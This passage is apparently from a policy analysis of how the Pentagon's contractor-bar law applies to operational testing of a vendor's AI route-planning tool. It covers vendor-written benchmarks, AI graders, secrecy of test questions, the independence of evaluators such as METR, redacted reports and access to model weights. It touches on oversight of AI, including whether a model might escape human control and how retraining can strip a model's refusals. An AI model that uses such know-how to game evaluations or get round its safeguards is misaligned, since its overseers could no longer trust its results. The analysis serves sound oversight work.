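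Subsection (e)(1) might not have prevented any of this, because the Institute had done the overlapping work for the Office of the Secretary of Defense, which is not a military department and arguably not a defense agency, and because the Institute rather than the Director had hired the consultants. GAO recommended that the Director require the Institute to disclose possible conflicts, so that someone other than the Institute could decide whether they mattered. An Institute official responded that the division advising the Director would stop working on the same weapons for any other sponsor except the office in charge of live-fire testing. The Institute also agreed not to staff an operational test with anyone who had analyzed the system for another sponsor since Congress created the Director's office.

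### Waivers and government testers

Congress required two published records of waivers. The Inspector General must assess them in semiannual reports, and subsection (g) has the Director describe each one in an annual report. But according to notes in the U.S. Code, a later law ended the requirement in (g) to send Congress that annual report, effective December 31, 2021. The Director's office has also removed its public reports from its website, so the Inspector General's reports are the better place to start counting waivers. A low count would not prove that conflicts were rare. For example, if the Institute's work for the Secretary's office falls outside (e)(1), it never required a waiver.

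The limit on criteria originally had no exceptions, so even a company that had tested a missile for the government and had never worked for its maker could not help set the criteria for the operational test. In October 1992, Congress exempted contractors that had taken part "solely as a representative of" the federal government. In October 1994, it changed the wording to "solely in testing for" the federal government.

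The 1994 wording seems narrower, because a consulting firm that helped the Army manage a weapon's development might have claimed to represent the government but could hardly claim to have done only testing.

The exemption does not apply to (e)(1). A company whose only work on the planning tool was testing it for the Army may therefore help the Army set its criteria, but the Director may not hire the company for advice on the tool without a waiver. This makes sense because the Director has to judge whether the Army's testing was adequate, and a company advising the Director would be judging its own work.

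### A benchmark written by the vendor

Section 4171 does not mention benchmarks or AI graders, so testers must infer from its general wording what a vendor may do. Most clearly, (e)(3) forbids a developer from writing a benchmark for the operational test, with its own questions, scoring rule and pass mark, because that is setting criteria.

It is less clear whether the restriction applies if the developer published the benchmark two years earlier and the testers choose it themselves. On a narrow reading, the testers established the criteria when they chose the benchmark, and the developer had no part in that choice. On a broad reading, "in any way" includes writing the scoring rule that the testers adopted. The broad reading gives more effect to those words and reflects how much a benchmark's author can influence a score.

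Suppose the planning tool finds a good route 95 percent of the time when the roads are intact, but only 60 percent of the time when the enemy has damaged some of them. If nine-tenths of the vendor's questions involve intact roads, the tool scores 91.5 percent. If the Army expects damage half the time, a test that reflected this would give a score of 77.5 percent. With a pass mark of 85 percent, the vendor's choice of questions turns a fail into a pass, even if every answer is graded accurately.

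The testers can avoid most of this by borrowing only individual questions from the vendor's benchmark. They should base the mix of easy and hard cases on the Army's war plans, and write the scoring rule and pass mark themselves. The vendor can still use its benchmark in developmental testing, where (e)(3) does not apply.

Simulations raise a similar problem. The Department of Defense's manual on testing AI tells operational testers to coordinate with the contractor when they combine a live system with a simulated environment. The contractor may be the only one who knows how to connect the two. But if it also helps decide which kinds of road damage the simulation includes, it comes close to setting the criteria.

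### A vendor's model as the grader

Testers who replay 10,000 requests may not have enough officers to grade all the answers, so they might use another AI model. If that model is the vendor's, the contractor bar doesn't clearly apply, because a model is not an employee. The bar would apply more clearly to a vendor engineer who adjusted the grader for an initial operational test, because that person would be helping to evaluate the results.

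Whether (e)(3) applies depends on how much the testers leave to the grader. If they tell it to "fail any route that uses a bridge on this list", they have set the criterion and the grader only applies it. If they tell it to "fail any unreasonable route", the criterion for what is reasonable in effect comes from the vendor's training of the model. A court might not accept that this makes the vendor "involved", but the testers would have little reason to trust the result.

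Even with a clear rule, the grader may make the same mistakes as the tool. Suppose 80 percent of the tool's routes are good. The grader passes 98 percent of the good routes, but also 30 percent of the bad ones because, like the tool, it overlooks notes about damaged bridges. The reported success rate is 0.80 × 98 + 0.20 × 30 = 84.4 percent.

The testers can correct this if officers mark a random sample of the answers by hand, which shows how often the grader passes good routes and bad ones:

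true rate = (reported rate − share of bad routes passed) ÷ (share of good routes passed − share of bad routes passed)

The corrected success rate here is (84.4 − 30) ÷ (98 − 30), or 80 percent. The sample has to be fairly large. If officers mark 500 answers, about 100 will be bad routes, and the estimate that the grader passes 30 percent of bad routes could be off by 9 percentage points either way. The corrected success rate could then be anywhere from about 77 to 82 percent. Marking 500 answers is still far less work than marking 10,000, and the result is more accurate than using the grader alone.

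A competitor's model may not share the tool's blind spots, but it may have its own, and the competitor might want the tool to fail. Read literally, "a system" in (e)(3) could also exclude a competitor that had built something else for the Pentagon. The testers could use graders from two companies and have officers settle the cases where the graders disagree. The officers would still need to mark some of the cases where the graders agree, since both could be wrong.

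### A company that works for both sides

Data-labeling companies pay people to mark examples as right or wrong so that a model can learn from them. Suppose one of them labeled routes for the developer of the planning tool's model and also tests AI systems for the Pentagon. The exemption for government testers does not cover it, because it has not taken part "solely" in testing for the government. If labeling counts as development, which seems right when the model learns from the labels what a good route is, the company cannot help set the criteria.

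The company could argue that it labeled general text for the developer years ago and never worked on a planning tool. That is a better argument, especially if the developer used the labels in an older model. The company could also offer to separate the staff who do the two jobs. Separating them might persuade the Director to waive (e)(1) and hire the company for advice, but it would not satisfy (e)(3), which applies to the whole company and has no waiver.

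The company might still mark the tool's answers using the testers' instructions. Subsection (e)(3) doesn't clearly forbid this, but whoever marks the answers sees the questions and learns which ones the tool got wrong. That information would be valuable to the company's other customer.

### Can testers keep their questions secret?

The department's AI manual separates two kinds of test data. Developers and testers share an ordinary test set, so that both measure the model in the same way. The operational testers keep an independent set to themselves, which must represent real operations, may include faulty inputs, and should grow over time. The program manager and the testers appoint a "trusted agent" to help develop and maintain the test data. A data-labeling company would have the right skills, but one that also works for the developer would be a bad choice.

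The manual excludes generative AI, but the reason for the rule also applies to language models, because a developer that knows the questions can train the model to answer them. If the model runs in the vendor's cloud, the testers have to send their questions to the vendor's computers. They can withhold the answers and the scoring rule, but the vendor's staff could probably work out the answers.

Whether the developer has received the data depends on what happens to the prompts. If the developer deletes them immediately and none of its employees can read them, the test questions are still secret for practical purposes. A contract can require this, but the testers can't confirm compliance from outside.

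The rule is easier to keep on isolated government hardware, where the developer never receives the prompts. In a classified commercial cloud, the developer may not have access to them either, as the court found for Claude, but the cloud company or the integrator might. If one company develops the model and runs the cloud, the testers must rely on that company's internal barriers.

When a model runs in the vendor's cloud, the safest assumption is that a question is secret only until the testers first use it. They can then move it to the shared set and write a new one. They can also check for leaks. Suppose they write 1,000 questions, randomly split them in half, and send only one half to the vendor's servers in March. In September, they send both halves. If an updated model gets 92 percent of the old half right and 80 percent of the new half, the most likely explanation is that someone trained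 it on the March questions. The gap is almost certainly not due to chance, and the random split rules out a systematic difference in difficulty. A small leak would be harder to detect, because a gap of at least three points, such as 83 percent versus 80 percent, would occur by chance more than a fifth of the time.

None of this protects the field exercise. The staff's prompts on the first morning show where the division is and what it is trying to do, and an engineer with access to them can read them during the test.

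### Evaluators who need the vendor's cooperation

Subsection (e) excludes people for what they have done and does not mention money, so an evaluator that tested a model for its developer free of charge is treated the same as one that charged a million dollars. Subsection (e) does not cover an evaluator that owns shares in the developer but has never worked on the system, so other rules have to. As GAO noted in 1990, the government's general contracting regulation tells agencies to prevent conflicts that could impair a contractor's objectivity.

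These distinctions can be hard to apply, as the work of METR, a nonprofit evaluator in Berkeley, shows. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as a partnership with the company, and a 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek and Qwen models as having no company involvement. METR accepts no payment for this work, and Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that it is funded by donations. But companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to models and free use of them, including for its own research and engineering.

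Suppose the Army's planning tool used GPT-5.6 Sol, and the Director wanted METR's advice. OpenAI is a Pentagon contractor, so METR may have taken part in testing "for another contractor". If so, the Director would need a waiver, and METR could not help set the criteria. METR could reasonably answer that it tested a general model, not the Army's tool, and did so for the public rather than for OpenAI. The question would hardly arise with the DeepSeek models.

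An evaluator may also go easy on a company because it hopes to be invited back. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that METR needs good relationships with companies, and that this made it more reluctant to contest their redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, and any careful author leaves out weak claims, but an evaluator that didn't need to be invited back might have contested more of the redactions.

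*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not independent enough for that role. The essay quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks METR itself would probably have to withdraw if its employees who deal with Anthropic had to be as independent as financial auditors. These ties don't show that METR got anything wrong. Section 4171 would not exclude anyone because of them, so the Director would have to ask about them separately.

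Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. This goes beyond subsection (e) by covering shareholders. But an evaluator that needs the company's permission to do next year's work seems operationally dependent on it to some degree, even if it takes no money from the company.

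### Access without freedom to report

An evaluator can have extensive access to a developer's information without being free to publish it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that from August 12 to October 29, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements and interviews with researchers. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR did not ask to use the unreleased models itself. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic had the right to redact any information that was not already public.

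Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic let METR publish that conclusion but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it did not want confidential details to help other developers move faster.

Readers could check only part of the case. In METR's main analysis of the benchmark scores, Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and METR thought that most of them fit the data about equally well. A reader could not tell from those figures alone whether the rate had risen slightly or nearly tripled. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

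METR could still disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether a finding depended heavily on them. It could also disagree with the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day under the same terms, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

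Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions, since a detailed account of how it speeds up research could help its competitors do the same. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have preferred fewer redactions but was willing to accept them if the alternative was no report, and suggested that Congress ask for the full version. Six weeks earlier, Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, had argued against relying on judgments that outsiders can't examine. Cotra, who works at METR but was expressing personal views, pointed out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. When experts disagree about the method, readers have much less reason to trust a conclusion if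 they can't see the evidence.

METR's reports on individual models raise the same issue on a smaller scale. Sato, a METR staff member, said the redactions in the report on OpenAI's GPT-5 had not affected its conclusions or tone. Sato thought it reasonable for the company to review a public report that was not meant as formal oversight. The Army could not make that argument about an operational test, which is formal oversight.

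The Director is in almost the opposite position to METR. Section 4171(b) requires the Director's report to reach the congressional defense committees in "precisely the same form", and with the same content, as the version sent to the Secretary of Defense. The Secretary may add comments but may not remove anything, and a vendor has no right to redact the report. But the Director has a legal right only to records in the Department of Defense, and a hosted model's logs may be on the vendor's machines.

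Anthropic's argument for redaction would be much weaker against the Director than against METR, because the Director can give Congress confidential information without showing it to the company's competitors. A vendor might still ask for the right to approve what the testers write, in return for access to its logs. If the Army agreed, the testers might learn why the model sent the convoys over the destroyed bridge but be unable to tell the division's commander.

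## Ways to test with less help from the vendor

A vendor can ask for a say over the testers' report because it has things they need, such as its logs and its engineers. The Army can weaken the vendor's bargaining position by designing the test of the planning tool to rely less on the vendor. Five arrangements could help, and the Army could combine several of them.

| Arrangement | Does the contractor bar allow it? | Bias | Realism | Main cost |
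|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government holds and runs the weights | Yes | Vendor has little chance to affect the exercise | High if the Army will run the model itself in war | Computers and skilled technicians |
| Vendor engineers on call, with approval and a log | Only for work planned for combat | Extra help becomes visible | High if repairs take as long as in war | Supervisors day and night |
| Vendor finishes elicitation before the test | Yes, as developmental testing | Vendor may not look hard for faults | Leaves the exercise undisturbed | Repeating part of the vendor's work |
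| Government team with deep access | Yes | Low, but the team needs the vendor's cooperation | Good for imitating a strong enemy | Scarce experts |
| Change in the law | Congress would decide | Depends on the safeguards | Depends on who gets in | Time, and staff to review waivers |

### What to ask for in the contract

The first four arrangements depend on what the vendor has agreed to provide. Paragraph 4.1.c of the Department of Defense's manual on testing AI lists useful things to ask for, including the developer's computing environment, training and validation data, models with their "trained parameters" (the weights), and training methods. Testers should get enough detail to evaluate the developer's own performance results.

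Under this paragraph, testers are to advise the program manager on contracts covering these subjects, but they gain no right to any of them. Other paragraphs are stricter. For example, the program manager must make sure that trained models, and the data rights needed to evaluate them, are available to the test working group. But the manual excludes generative AI, so a frontier developer can say that none of this applies to its model.

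No public evidence shows that any frontier developer has granted the Pentagon everything on the list. Anthropic cannot access the copies of Claude on classified networks, but that does not mean the Army's testers may inspect the weights or train the model further.

If the Army can't get the whole list, it should probably give up the training methods first. Testers can find out whether the planning tool avoids destroyed bridges without knowing how the developer chose its training settings. They have a much greater need for complete logs, a version that doesn't change, and the ability to restart the model.

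The Army could borrow the model contract terms that Congress has requested for the intelligence agencies. Section 6602(d) of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 requires the agencies' chief information officer to write terms that cover rights to technical data and "minimize dependency on proprietary information", according to *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025), a summary by the law firm WilmerHale.

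The Pentagon's bargaining position also depends on how many vendors it can choose from. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026, ordered a review of procurement within 120 days to ensure "rapid onboarding" of the most advanced models from multiple vendors, according to Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*. If several vendors are available, the Army can turn down one that refuses access. But pressure to install the newest model quickly makes it harder for an official to negotiate over logs.

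### Weights that the government runs

In this arrangement, the Army gets a copy of the model and its own technicians run it, in the exercise and in war. Neither section 4171 nor department policy prohibits this, because the vendor's employees have no role in the test. The technicians can restart the model themselves, and the testers can replay the bridge request on the same version.

The computers are expensive. A model with a trillion weights takes a terabyte at one byte per weight, so several high-end AI processors are needed just to hold it in memory. A headquarters that moves often would have to carry them, along with their power supply and cooling, or reach a data center over a link that an enemy could cut. The Army would also need technicians on every shift.

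A vendor has good reasons to refuse. Its weights may be its most valuable property, and it can't recall a stolen copy. A 2026 bill in the U.S. Congress, covering companies that supply frontier models to the department, counts theft of weights as a "covered incident". A vendor might reasonably ask who would be responsible if the theft happened at an Army data center. The vendor would also lose practical control over how the Army used the model, because anyone with the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing requests.

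As a compromise, the vendor could deliver the weights encrypted, on machines designed to run the model without letting anyone copy it. Soldiers could restart the model, freeze it and keep its logs. They could retrain it only with the vendor's permission, so some kinds of elicitation would still need the vendor's help.

### Open-weight models

Testers don't need the vendor's help with an open-weight model, because anyone can download the weights. They can keep one version for years, remove its safeguards and attack it thousands of times without showing the developer any of their questions. If the Army has no contract with the developer, the contractor bar doesn't cover the developer's employees, though it could still cover the company that builds the planning tool around the model.

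The drawback is that open-weight models tend to be less capable, because companies usually keep the weights of their best models private. The capability gap in convoy planning could be larger or smaller than the gap on published benchmarks, so the Army would have to compare the models on its own routes.

A weaker model that soldiers can repair may still be about as useful as a stronger one that they can't. Suppose the open model gets 65 percent of routes right and the closed one 85 percent, and each fails once in every 20 hours of operation. Army technicians repair the open model in half an hour, so it is available 97.6 percent of the time. The closed model waits six hours for the vendor and is available 76.9 percent of the time. If requests arrive evenly and cannot wait, the share that gets a good route is:

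- Open model: 0.65 × 97.6 = 63 percent.
- Closed model: 0.85 × 76.9 = 65 percent.

If the closed model's repairs took more than about 6 hours and 50 minutes on average, the open model would produce more good routes. But it would also answer 34 percent of all requests wrongly, compared with about 12 percent for the closed model. The closed model would leave another 23 percent unanswered. Officers who get no answer know they have to plan the route themselves, but a wrong answer may lead them to send trucks to a destroyed bridge. On these figures, I expect most commanders would prefer the closed model.

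If the open model is cheap to run, the tool could ask it the same question several times and compare the answers. This would remove some random errors but would not help if the model overlooked the note about the bridge every time.

The Army can't always use the strongest open model, because Congress has banned the department from using or acquiring AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Secretary may grant case-by-case waivers for purposes that include research and evaluation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Testers might therefore get a waiver to study a Chinese model, but probably not to use one for planning convoys.

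An enemy can download an open model and spend months looking for messages that mislead it. The Army's testers could do the same, so they could imitate such an enemy fairly well. A closed model is harder for the testers to study, and harder for the enemy too, at least until someone steals the weights.

### Vendor engineers on call

If the vendor keeps the weights, the Army can still control when the vendor's engineers access the system. They have no access to the division's service when the exercise starts. If the model fails, the division calls the ordinary help line. The test director checks that the support plan covers the repair, opens access for one named engineer, and closes it when the repair is done. The log records every command.

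The test director's approval doesn't make the repair lawful. If the contractor bar applies, the engineer must still have a planned role in combat, and department policy requires one in real missions. The log lets the testers see when the vendor has done more than it would in war and report those results separately, but it doesn't make the engineer impartial.

Waiting for approval can distort the repair times. A ten-minute wait adds less than 3 percent to a six-hour repair but a third to a 30-minute repair. The testers should record the wait separately and leave it out of the average repair time, unless units will need similar approval in war.

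A test director could easily approve 13 repairs in two weeks, but could not judge hundreds of routine changes to a large cloud service. The test plan could therefore let the vendor replace broken hardware without approval, require approval for restarts, and delay any change to the weights, standing instructions or filters until the testers pause the exercise.

This is probably the cheapest of the five arrangements. The Army needs at least three people to cover the day in eight-hour shifts, plus someone who understands the commands. It also has to trust a log that the vendor may keep on its own machines. As a check, the testers could send the same 50 requests every hour. A sudden change in the error rate would suggest that someone had altered the model without logging the change.

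The vendor's best objection is that it has other customers, and if a fault takes the whole service down, it can't leave them all offline while a test director considers a request. In that case, the testers should let the vendor fix the fault and should record what it did. Giving the division a separate copy of the service would avoid the problem, but the test would be realistic only if the division will also have a separate copy in war. A vendor may also worry that its commands will reveal how its system works, which a confidentiality agreement could partly address.

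### Elicitation handed over before the test

The vendor's researchers can do most of their elicitation in the months before the exercise. They would then give the testers their best prompts, the software that runs the model, the attacks that worked, and full records of their attempts, including the failures. They would stop after an agreed date.

Section 4171 permits this because the U.S. Code's definition of an operational test does not include laboratory work done months earlier. Because of subsection (e)(3), the vendor must leave out any pass mark or scoring rules for the operational test.

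The boundary between contractor and operational testing may become harder to draw. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) says the Director's office plans to use data from contractor testing and wants to "greatly reduce, if not eliminate" the separation between contractor, developmental and operational tests. Combined tests could save time and find faults earlier. But the vendor's staff must stay out of any event that counts toward an initial operational test that the contractor bar covers, even if the event is also a developmental test. The test plan should list those events before anyone runs them.

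The testers can check the vendor's records by repeating a sample of the recorded attacks. Suppose the vendor hands over records of 1,000 attacks, and 5 percent of the records are wrong in ways that a repeat would reveal. If a government team repeats 60 attacks chosen at random, it has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error.

That check cannot reveal an attack the vendor never tried, and a vendor that wants to sell the tool has little reason to spend its last week looking for an embarrassing failure. The Army could pay a bonus for each serious weakness the vendor reports and withhold part of the fee until a separate team has searched for others. The vendor may still resist giving the government a written list of ways to defeat its product, because an enemy could steal the list or a competitor might obtain it.

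### A government team with deep access

A separate team could do the elicitation if the developer gave the team an unfiltered model, the model's full reasoning and a way to train the model further. The team might work for a government agency or for a federally funded research center such as the Institute for Defense Analyses. The contractor bar would not cover the team's members, since the system contractor doesn't employ them. They could look for weaknesses before the exercise and play the enemy during it, which the vendor's researchers usually can't. The Director would still have to check the advisers for conflicts of interest under subsection (e).

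Britain's AI Security Institute had roughly this kind of access to GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. The nearest American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give CAISI's predecessor access to major new models before and after release. Both companies worked with CAISI in 2025, when it found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day.

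These agreements depend on the companies' consent, and an agreement with the Commerce Department gives the Army no right to the model. The Army may find it easier to use the results. Section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 act requires a Pentagon team to write a standard framework for assessing AI models, including procedures for using other federal agencies' assessments. The text is in the AGORA database of AI laws, under *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025).

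The framework may come too late for the planning tool. It is due by June 2027, and the department has until January 2028 to assess its major AI systems. Basumallik and colleagues point out that developers release new frontier models many times a year. The definition of a major system also excludes systems with fewer than 500 users in the department each year and systems the department has used only for research or testing. A tool that has not been fielded would therefore not need an assessment before its operational test, although the Army could ask for one.

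A developer may refuse deep access for the same reasons it refuses to hand over weights. It could reduce the risk by having the team work at the developer's offices, on the developer's machines. But the team would then depend on the developer for computing power and could not easily keep its work secret from the developer. For classified attacks on a military system, the Army would probably need a copy of the model in a government facility.

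### Does the government have the people?

The government needs people who can check the vendor's work, but the Director's office lost much of its staff in 2025. Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth's memo of May 27, 2025, titled *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, limited the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and ended its contractor support within seven days. The office could ask for contractors again after 60 days, subject to review by the Deputy Secretary.

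The office lost most of its civilians by every count, though counts of the earlier staff differ. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) cites a defense official who gave a total of 94, including 82 civilians. GAO's table of authorized civilian posts adds up to 89. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports a GAO figure of 126 civilian positions, of which 106 were filled. The counts may cover different groups of posts.

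Hegseth justified the reorganization by saying that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work, and that the changes would speed up fielding and save more than $300 million a year. Some outsiders saw an opportunity. Jones (2025), in *After DOT&E*, argued that the reorganization could lead to a leaner system of continuous testing better suited to software, but only with investment in digital test tools and a modern workforce.

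CBS News reported that Robert Behler, who led the office during the first Trump administration, doubted that 30 people could do everything the law requires. William LaPlante, a former Pentagon acquisition chief, was more concerned about the outside experts. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*, he calls them people "you can't just grab off the street". According to the article, AI and complex software will increase the need for them.

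The Institute for Defense Analyses manages the department's raw test data, and the loss of contractor support soon left the Director's staff without access to those data for about two months, according to a letter from members of Congress published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026). The government can thus depend on a contractor for its evidence even when the contractor sells no weapons. GAO raised the possibility of the department running its own data repository.

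The office has since recovered some posts, but unevenly. GAO's table shows that the office's cyber assessment program fell from 10 authorized civilian posts to 5, then recovered to 9 by January 2026. The land warfare group, which would presumably oversee an Army planning tool, fell from 19 to 4 and had recovered only to 5. The office may therefore be better able to assess a cyberattack on the tool than whether a division can plan convoys with it.

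Congress has tried to protect this capacity. Section 904 of the fiscal 2026 act requires the Secretary to request enough money for the Director's duties and for support from federally funded research centers. The members who signed the August 2026 letter said the department was not meeting these requirements. Appropriators had also ordered a report on the cuts within two months of their spending bill becoming law, according to Bloomberg (2026), but the members wrote that Congress still had no such analysis as of May. Under section 1507, the Secretary must also give Congress a certification before eliminating certain cyber assessment and attack teams that support operational tests.

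The Director's office can leave the elicitation to others. The Army's test agency runs the exercise, and a research center or CAISI could study the model. But the Director's office still needs a few people who can judge the quality of that work. Without them, the vendor's explanation of the bridge error may go unchallenged.

### Changing the law

Congress could let the Director waive the contractor bar in special cases. It could require the same written determination and Inspector General's review that subsection (e)(2) requires for advisers, plus a prompt report to its own committees. Congress set a similar requirement in section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 act. When the department waives its policy on autonomous weapons, it must give an unclassified notice within 30 days, stating the reason for the waiver and how long it will last.

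The combat-role exception already admits the contractor staff the division would have in war, so a waiver would mainly admit people who would not be there. If a waiver let the vendor's best engineers repair the planning tool, the Army would learn little from the repair times about the support it will have in war.

A waiver is easier to justify when the vendor's staff would not be helping the division. The vendor's researchers might advise the government team that plays the enemy, because they know the model's weaknesses. They would still have a reason to hold back their best attacks, so the government team should make the decisions and report the advice it received. A waiver might also let an engineer investigate a dangerous fault while the testers suspend the exercise. In both cases, the Director could require the testers to exclude the vendor's work from the division's results.

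Waivers tend to become routine if granting one is easier than planning the test properly. An understaffed office might approve a vendor's request because it has nobody else to do the work. Congress could limit that risk by requiring the Director to explain why no government team could do the work, and by letting the waiver expire after a few years.

Congress could make a larger change by writing a rule for software services that applies to anyone who can alter the system's answers during the test, regardless of who employs them. The rule would cover the model's developer and the cloud company as well as the prime contractor. It could require a fixed or recorded version of the system, a complete log, and support no better than the troops will have in war. It could also apply to tests of major updates, which the current bar does not cover.

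Vendors would probably object to this more than to a waiver, since it would restrict many companies that the contractor bar does not affect. The Pentagon might object that it would slow purchases that Congress has just tried to speed up. Both concerns are reasonable, and a full field exercise for every new model would be far too much. But logging repairs and recording versions would delay an update very little.

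Congress could consider such a rule now because it is already revising the laws on testing software. Besides changing the alternative testing route, the U.S. Senate's defense bill for fiscal 2027 would limit some funds pending a report on the software acquisition pathway and revisions to how the department carries it out. The contractor bar doesn't apply to programs on that pathway, so waiving it would not affect them. A rule for software services could cover them only if Congress wrote it to apply whichever pathway a program office chooses.
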